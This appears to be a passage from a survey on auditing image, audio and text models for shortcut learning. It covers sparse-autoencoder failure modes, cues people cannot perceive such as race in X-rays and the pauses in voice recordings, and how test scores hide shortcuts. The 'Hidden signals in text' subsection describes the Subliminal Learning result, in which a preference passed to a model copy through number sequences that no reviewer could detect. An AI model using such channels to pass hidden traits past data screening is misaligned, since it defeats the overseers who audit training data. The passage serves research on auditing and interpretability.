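Splitting is a documented fault in which several latents share one feature. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where at least ten latents divided a single yes/no property of the sentence. Each responded to a small group of prompts with no obvious theme. Splitting can occur without finer detail in the network. In artificial data with only two true features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

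Splitting a feature across several latents makes a shortcut harder to find statistically. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the copyright tag had a correlation of 0.43 with "horse". If ten latents each respond to two of the 20 tagged photographs, each latent has a correlation of 0.13 with "horse". That is slightly below the 0.14 that the best of 16,384 unrelated latents would reach by chance.

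Absorption leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise looks correct. Shi and colleagues report on a latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that responded to words beginning with S but not to the word "short". Because "short" always begins with S, the SAE can build the "begins with S" part into the direction for "short" and activate one latent instead of two. Switching off the latent for "short" sharply reduced the model's tendency toward the correct first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, although this figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. A latent's top examples can't reveal this fault, because the missing inputs don't activate it.

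SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. Three SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variation, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Part of this error is systematic, and larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same inputs as smaller ones.

SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The team gave four types of SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variation in the activations,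 because the common features account for most of it. A watermark that appears only occasionally would be among the features they missed.

### How a core feature and its shortcut come to share a latent

The most serious fault for an auditor arises when two features are correlated and the SAE allows too few active latents. Suppose it can use only one latent per photograph. With the correct horse and tag directions, it must leave out one of a tagged horse's two features, and the squared error is 25 whichever it leaves out. If training changes the tag direction into a "tagged horse" direction, (0.99, 0.14), a single latent reconstructs the tagged horse perfectly, and untagged horses still have their own latent. The squared error rises only for photographs with a tag and no horse, from 0 to 12.5. The blended dictionary therefore has the lower total error whenever tagged horses are more than half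 as common as tags without horses, but it has no latent for the tag alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this kind of blending with artificial data. They used five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Each feature was active in 40% of inputs, for an average of two active features per input. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly.

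The researchers then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that any change would come from the training itself. The SAE moved away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature, but none of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative instead, the four latents took on a negative component of the first feature. In the same way, a latent for "car" could come to include the absence of a tag.

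A larger experiment used 50 features with an average of 11 active per input. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a blend. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, whereas an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and the wrong dictionary would have scored better on that measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so a small step towards blending always lowers the error. Too high an L0 also produced blends, but many latents stayed correct.

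Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Blended latents should overlap more with each other. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, the average overlap rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Latents also picked out known concepts best at around that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Overlap often stays near its minimum across a wide range of L0 values, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the right one.

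A shortcut's cue is correlated with the core feature, so the two are likely to blend, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not study shortcuts. The top examples of a latent for tagged horses would again suggest the name "horse". Switching the latent off would remove both features, so the model's score for "horse" would fall whether the model relied on the tag or the horse. To notice anything wrong, the auditor would need photographs of tags without horses, which the dataset lacks.

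Shi and colleagues point out that networks themselves sometimes merge correlated features, so a blended latent isn't always an SAE error. If the network stores horses and tags along nearly the same direction, a shared latent describes it accurately, and no choice of sparsity will separate them.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

The usual scores for SAEs don't reliably show whether a dictionary has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping part of each one at or near its random initial values. In one version, they froze the latents' directions. In another, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they froze the encoder.

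The team tested how interpretable the latents were by giving a language model up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and asking it for a description. A second language model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 200 latents. The team also measured how well a single latent could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and whether changing latents could edit one fact about a city without changing others. The table compares ordinary SAEs with the version whose directions could move slightly.

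| Test | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |

These near-random dictionaries are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, which leaves a lot of freedom in a layer with 2,304 dimensions. The version with completely fixed directions did worse on some tests, explaining only 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing, but it identified concepts from a single latent about as well as the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, which is again the problem of picking the best match among unrelated features. They present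 their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

Shi and colleagues qualify their results. The parts of the SAE that they had not held fixed, such as the thresholds or the other half of the SAE, still learned from the data. The editing test was informative at only one of the three layers, because both kinds of SAE scored around 0.5 at the other two. When the concept test used five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs pulled ahead by 3–8%.

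Shi and colleagues report that trained SAEs did much better than SAEs with fixed random directions on one test. The test, from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), uses a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this and what information they pass on. The test checks whether changing a few latents has the same effect on the answer as swapping in the activations from a different sentence.

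The training data mattered too. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to a dictionary built by hand from the known properties, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although they had also received less tuning. An auditor might therefore do better to train an SAE on the classifier's own inputs than to download a general one. But those inputs also contain the spurious correlation at full strength, so the SAE is more likely to combine the core feature and the shortcut in one latent.

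## Cues people cannot perceive or put into words

Even if a dictionary gave every feature its own latent, the auditor would still have to recognise what each latent responds to. Some cues are too faint or too widely spread for people to see or hear. Others are easy to perceive, but people describe them wrongly or can't describe them at all.

### Race in medical images

Standard image networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, though most radiologists assume that no person can tell race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained such networks in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On new chest X-rays from the same source as the training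 data, the networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On X-rays from other sources, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.98. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and, less accurately, from mammograms (0.81).

The team looked for an explanation that a doctor would recognise. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore explain more than the other tests suggest, although a smaller training set could also account for the drop.

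Spoiling the images did surprisingly little harm:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Brightest areas clipped, to hide bone | 0.96 |
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or higher | above 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Areas that a heatmap marked as important covered up | 0.67 or more |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |

The networks recognised race better than chance from images of only 4 × 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Networks trained on images that kept only the fine detail still recognised race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. No single region, level of detail or bodily trait accounted for the result.

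A network that diagnoses disease can learn to use race as a shortcut if race and disease are correlated in the training data. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) warn that such a network could misdiagnose every Black patient without a radiologist noticing, because radiologists can't see race in the image and usually don't have it on file. An auditor who knows the patients' race can compare error rates between groups without seeing the cue, which is why Gichoya and colleagues want datasets to include self-reported race. This comparison only works for attributes that someone has thought to record.

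### Recognising race and relying on it

Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that disease models probably use cues related to race in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, argue that predicting race from a disease model's features doesn't show that the model uses race. A network can encode race without using it, just as the toy layer could encode a copyright tag that the model ignored. Failure to predict race, however, would be good evidence that the model doesn't use it. They compare the method to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

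The networks seem to rely partly on how staff take the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that acquisition settings affect the prediction of race, and that correcting for them narrows the gap in missed diagnoses between groups. Gichoya and colleagues had found that race prediction still worked within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment. The two results are compatible because staff can position patients or set the exposure differently on the same machine.

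*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a weaker effect in ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well. They appeared to predict race through other known differences between the groups. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a program that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. That conclusion seems too strong, because the program can only report differences that words can express.

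### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Sometimes a prediction is so absurd that it reveals a shortcut. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. These scores are modest, but there is no medical reason for them to be above chance (0.5).

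An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), suggests how it could happen. Using the same collection of X-rays, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the group predicted with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken each one. Patients and their outcomes also differed between centres, so a network that recognises the centre can predict anything else that varies with it, which could well include diet. Hill, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, said a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

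Nobody would believe that a knee joint shows whether a patient likes beer. But if the researchers had used the same network to predict which patients would later need surgery, people could have mistaken a similar score for a medical discovery.

### Diagnosis from silence

Sound recordings can have the same problem. Researchers hope to detect conditions such as Parkinson's disease from a patient's voice, and they train their models on a handful of public collections. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, audited five of these. From each recording, they removed everything that a speech detector marked as speech and joined what was left. They then trained a classifier on this leftover audio and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the full recording and on its first second, which in most of the collections seldom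 contained the participant's voice.

The table gives weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for one of the three methods used to turn sound into numbers. F1 combines the share of the model's answers for a label that are right with the share of that label's cases that the model finds.

| Collection and task | Full recording | First second | Speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (a disorder of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
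| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to identify where the recording took place. Removing the speech gave an equal or better score in 8 of the 15 comparisons across the three methods and five collections.

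The evidence varies a lot between collections. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The three scores of 0.74, with or without speech, are not much better. TORGO has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. In MDVR-KCL, removing the speech lowered the score with all three methods, as it should if the classifier had been using the voice. NeuroVoz is more worrying because its documentation says that everyone was recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment, yet with the other two methods the scores without speech were within 0.01 of those for the full recording. Jouaiti and Ma also cite an earlier study of the Pitt corpus, in which silent segments alone identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy.

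Jouaiti and Ma could not say what the cue was. In TORGO, the most influential measurements were of loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But after they adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness, the classifier still scored 0.92 on audio without speech. Removing background noise raised some scores and lowered others. Some of the information may be medical, because the gaps between words can contain breathing. A clinician listening to these recordings would focus on the speech and have little reason to suspect the pauses.

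### Why diffuse cues are hard to point to

A copyright tag occupies one corner of a picture, so an auditor can point to it, cover it up or paste it somewhere else, but a diffuse cue is spread thinly over the whole input. Suppose a scanner leaves a fixed pattern on every picture, making half the pixels brighter by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the other half darker by 0.5. If the pixels also vary at random by about 20, nobody could see the pattern. A network can detect it by adding the pixels where the pattern is bright, subtracting those where it is dark, and dividing the result by the total number of pixels. In a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, the random variation then averages out to about 20/512, or 0.04, while the pattern still contributes 0.5, about 13 times as much.

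Covering part of the picture barely affects this sum. With any one ninth removed, the pattern still stands out by a factor of 12, and a single ninth on its own gives a factor of about 4. Gichoya and colleagues found something similar for race, though the similarity doesn't prove that race is encoded this way. A heatmap wouldn't help either, because it would spread the attribution across 262,144 pixels and look evenly grey. A slight background blur, which researchers have used to test explanation tools, is also diffuse.

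The pattern might not even have a fixed position. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) considered whether networks identify race from how often each shade of grey occurs, rather than from the shapes in the X-ray. If networks use this count, there would be no spot in the image to point to, because the count doesn't record where each shade appears.

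In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of cue in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. They blacked out a rectangle around the lungs and trained networks on what remained. The AUCs ranged from 0.74 for pneumonia to between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of X-rays with the lungs removed found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. On X-rays from a different collection, most of the networks' AUCs fell close to 0.5, which is chance, so the networks had probably learned something specific to PadChest.

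The team then covered up patches of each image and measured how the output changed. In some images, this highlighted a pacemaker, which doctors can easily recognise as a sign of existing heart trouble. In others, it highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues add that a method that explains one image at a time could entirely miss noise from a particular scanner.

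Comparing many heatmaps statistically can help. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, divide images into regions and rank the regions by their importance to three models: the model under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts a suspected attribute such as sex. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model may be using the attribute. The method can tell local from diffuse shortcuts even if nobody can see the cue, but the auditor must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, report that local and diffuse shortcuts also show up differently across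 a network's layers, so an auditor who checks only the last layer may miss evidence.

### Predictive patterns in ordinary photographs

Invisible cues may also be common in data that nobody has mishandled. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started from the fact that tiny changes to a photograph, too small for people to notice, can make a network give the wrong answer. They argued that these changes often alter real patterns that help to predict the label. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a feature f(x) computed from the image x, they call the feature useful if

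E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. The scanner pattern would be non-robust in this sense if it correlated with a diagnosis, because changing every pixel by a single grey level reverses it.

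The experiment that tested this used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Pick a wrong label at random for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a ship.
2. Change the photograph very slightly, until an already trained network answers "cat".
3. Store the changed photograph under the label "cat". To a person it is still a ship with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

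The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A second version replaced each class with the next one in a fixed order, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned mostly from the small changes.

Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the randomly labelled version, which makes 63.3% an overestimate, but the leakage does not explain the result from the second version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed small changes that fool one network but from which a new network learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Eric Wallace trained a network only on unaltered pictures that another network had misclassified, using those wrong labels, and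 it still learned to classify ordinary photographs, so learning from labels that look wrong doesn't always require hidden patterns. More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as those that learn without labels.

The second version of the experiment still supports the central claim that networks can learn from label-related patterns people don't notice. But these patterns also predicted labels for new photographs from the same source, so they are not necessarily spurious. An auditor who detected one would have to find out whether it holds for photographs from other sources, and could not judge this by looking at it.

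### Hidden signals in text

Text can also contain patterns that its readers can't find. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. This training increased how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% of the time to more than 60%. Neither people nor language models could detect the preference by examining the numbers.

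The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not start from the same or very similar weights, so the numbers do not contain a message about owls that every model could read. According to the team, training a copy to imitate the first model's outputs moves all of its weights towards those of the first model, including the ones behind the preference. The preference is also not a shortcut in the usual sense, because no cue stands in for a label. The result matters most to auditors who screen model-written text used to train another version of the same model, and reading that text more carefully would not help them.

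### Visible features that resist description

A cue can also be visible and local but still hard to name. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Their explanation method highlighted the optic disc, where an eye doctor would also look. Doctors compare the size of the cup, a hollow inside the disc, with the size of the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but further tests showed that it influenced the networks. A heatmap that covers the disc looks the same whether a network uses the relative size of the cup or the size of the disc alone.

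*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understand the features of six image models. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and selected the latents that contributed most to that model's decisions on a fixed set of 559 photographs.

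Earlier studies showed people the pictures that most activate a feature, then asked which of two new pictures would also activate it. Colin and colleagues found that people could often rule out the wrong picture without understanding the feature. When the researchers replaced the top pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. The order of the two models reversed when scores were measured from these baselines instead of from 50%.

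The new experiments had no wrong picture to rule out. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that the team had generated to activate it strongly, nine photographs that also did so, and a heatmap for each photograph. They then did one of two tasks:

- In the pointing task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click on an area of average activation scores 50, and one on the peak scores 100.
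- In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program scored how well the description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs (plausibility) and how similar it was to other people's descriptions of the same feature (agreement). For plausibility, unrelated descriptions average 0.19 and the highest scores are around 0.35.

The team analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed its checks.

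| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the older model of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but the model came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, and six models are too few to establish that confidence is generally misleading, but they are enough to show that an auditor shouldn't treat feeling that they understand a feature as evidence that they do.

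The best predictor of a model's scores was locality, the degree to which its features are active in small areas of the picture. Locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with plausibility. People therefore struggle with diffuse features even when they can see everything in the picture, because they have to guess what the active areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored over eight points higher on pointing than DINOv2.

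Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how capable a model is, but the evidence for this is weaker. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant by their test. All six correlations between interpretability and accuracy at classifying and segmenting images were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable models could well be harder to understand.

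None of the scores shows whether a description names the property the model uses. Plausibility measures how well the description fits the photographs the participant saw, and agreement only shows that other people had the same idea. "Horse" would score well on both even for a latent that had merged horses with copyright tags.

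## Why test scores and sampled errors leave shortcuts hidden

An auditor who can't interpret a model's features can still check its answers. Developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and count how many of these held-out examples the model gets right. However, a random split leaves the same correlations in the training and held-out data. A model that identifies horses by a copyright tag therefore gets every tagged horse right, and none of those photographs appear among the errors an auditor reads.

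Chest X-rays of collapsed lungs show how this inflates a score. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A network that relies on the tube does well on patients already being treated, but patients who still need a diagnosis don't have a tube. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the public CheXpert collection and tested them on X-rays from CheXpert and a second collection, NIH-CXR14. Each test set had 300 collapsed lungs and 300 other X-rays, none of which showed a drain. The table gives the AUCs.

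| Collapsed lungs in the test set | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A developer would normally see only a mixed score like those in the middle row, which are roughly the average of the other two rows. Testing on a second collection wouldn't have exposed the problem, because drains and collapsed lungs occur together there too. Part of the gap could be due to severity, since severe collapses may be easier to see and more likely to need a drain. To make the comparison, the team needed to know about drains and have people label them.

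### How many counterexamples a sample contains

If a share q of inputs are counterexamples, a random sample of m inputs contains none of them with probability

(1 − q)^m

For q = 1% and m = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Share of counterexamples | Chance that 100 inputs include none | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 1,197 |
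| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

One counterexample is rarely conclusive, because a single tagged car looks like an oddity. At q = 1%, a sample of 100 has only a 26% chance of including two or more such cars.

Reading the model's errors is more efficient than reading random inputs, as long as the errors include counterexamples. The size of the advantage can be calculated for UrbanCars, a dataset introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022). The task is to tell city cars from country cars in pictures that show a car in the middle, a background, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow on the right. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. A network with standard training had 97.6% accuracy on test pictures weighted to have the same mix. The accuracy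 in the first row and the shares in the last column follow from the paper's other figures.

| Picture | Share of pictures | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 90.25% | 99.2% | 31% |
| Only the background is unusual | 4.75% | 82.3% | 35% |
| Only the object is unusual | 4.75% | 86.4% | 27% |
| Both are unusual | 0.25% | 28.4% | 7% |

Counterexamples make up about 10% of the pictures but 69% of the errors, so an auditor who read the errors would have a good chance of noticing the backgrounds. The network's worst failure, on pictures with two unusual cues, is harder to find. It gets most of these pictures wrong, but a test set of 1,000 would contain only two or three.

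Additional shortcuts make the worst cases even rarer. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the animal 95% of the time. The networks correctly classified 99.2% of ordinary test pictures but none of those with the worst combination of cues. According to Alavi's theory, all four cues indicate the wrong animal in that combination. A random test set would need about 160,000 pictures to contain one such picture on average.

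Looking for errors in the training data works no better, because a network that trains for long enough can memorise the few counterexamples to a shortcut and get them right. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that by the end of training the loss no longer separates counterexamples from other examples. But when Kumar applied a fixed change to the inputs, the network's answers flipped far more often on counterexamples than on examples that fitted the shortcut.

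A shortage of counterexamples also affects developers who use held-out data to choose between models. Delzer and Bender found that this choice becomes unreliable when the data has very few examples from the minority groups. With only two such examples, a model's accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer can decide which model is chosen.

### Averages on data from elsewhere

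Average scores can hide shortcuts even when researchers test models on data from a new source, where a spurious correlation should break. Across many such tests, models that do better on the original data also do better on the new data, and people commonly take this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the pattern can result from averaging over very different examples. They used a program to search the new data for groups where it fails. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, despite a high average there.

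*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers a simpler explanation for many popular tests, which is that the spurious correlation doesn't change in a harmful way in the new data. A model can then pass while still relying on its shortcut, as the networks could have done with chest drains.

Some programs try to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail when the data contain subgroups with a strong spurious correlation. The same kind of program worked reasonably well on subgroups without one, so the spurious correlation probably caused the failure.

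### Equal scores from different cues

When a dataset has no counterexamples, a test score can't show which cue a model uses. Suppose every horse photograph has a tag and no other photograph does. Let c be +1 for a horse and −1 for anything else, and let s be +1 for a tag and −1 for no tag. A model computes

f = w × c + (1 − w) × s

and answers "horse" if f is positive. Since c and s always agree in this dataset, f equals c whatever the weight w is, and every such model has a perfect score. A tagged car has c = −1 and s = +1, which gives f = 1 − 2w. The model with w = 0.9 gets −0.8 and is right, while the model with w = 0.1 gets 0.8 and answers "horse".

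D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Retrained copies from such a procedure can each have different faults. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which the best possible score requires a shortcut. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that isn't in the picture. If so, any model with the best score has to use the marks, and retrained copies should share that fault.

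To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The networks all scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard score did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the pixelated pictures.

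Their language experiments measured how much models relied on associations between gender and profession. The team trained BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of a new task. The 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The team then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. Models with better test scores were not clearly more or less dependent on gender.

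The results of auditing one model therefore may not hold for a retrained copy, even if the data, code and test score are the same. The experiments also show that a model could score well without depending strongly on gender, so developers could have chosen a less dependent model if they had known to test for this.

### Removing one shortcut of several

Finding one shortcut can give an auditor false confidence. Li and colleagues applied four correction methods to UrbanCars, which has two misleading cues, the background and an object, but labelled only one cue at a time. All four methods reduced the network's reliance on the labelled cue and increased its reliance on the other. The largest effect came from SUBG, which trains on equal numbers of pictures from each labelled group. With only the object labelled, the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds grew from 15.4 to 60.2 percentage points.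 With only the background labelled, the loss on unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points.

Methods that infer the shortcut from an early stage of training had similar trouble. After one pass through the data, 82.6% of the network's answers matched the background. After a second pass, about 71% matched the background and about 71% matched the object. One such method, JTT, gives extra weight to the examples that a briefly trained network gets wrong. When that network had trained for one pass, JTT reduced the problem with backgrounds but worsened the one with objects. When it had trained for two, JTT did the reverse.

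Li and colleagues describe this as one shortcut becoming stronger when another is removed. Alavi's later analysis suggests that a shortcut can do more damage without becoming stronger. In this simplified model, the core feature and the cues each add to or subtract from the score for the correct answer, and a positive total means a correct answer. Suppose the core feature, the car, counts for 2, and the two cues, the background and the object, count for 3 and 2.

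| Picture | Both cues in use | Object cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the background is unusual | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Only the object is unusual | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Both are unusual | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The background counts for 3 throughout, but removing the object cue turns a correct answer into a wrong one when the background is unusual, because the object had been offsetting the misleading background. But the lowest score rises from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing a cue in this model never lowers accuracy on the worst group. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on pictures with two unusual cues rose with all four methods, whichever cue had labels.

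Alavi found the same pattern in image networks, although the effect on realistic pictures was small. In photographs of birds with both a background cue and a watermark, removing the background cue lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. With the four artificial cues, removing one that had been compensating for another lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. The theory assumes that cues add up and are independent given the label, which real cues often aren't. It also may not fully explain an increase as large as the one with SUBG.

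The table also shows a weakness in tests of reliance. When both cues in a picture match, swapping only the background lowers the score from 7 to 1, and swapping only the object lowers it to 3. Neither swap changes the answer, so an auditor who counts changed answers would conclude that the network uses neither cue, even though swapping both makes it fail. Alavi gave networks eight such cues and changed one at a time. Counting changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the score found all eight.

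### Which of two coinciding features a classifier follows

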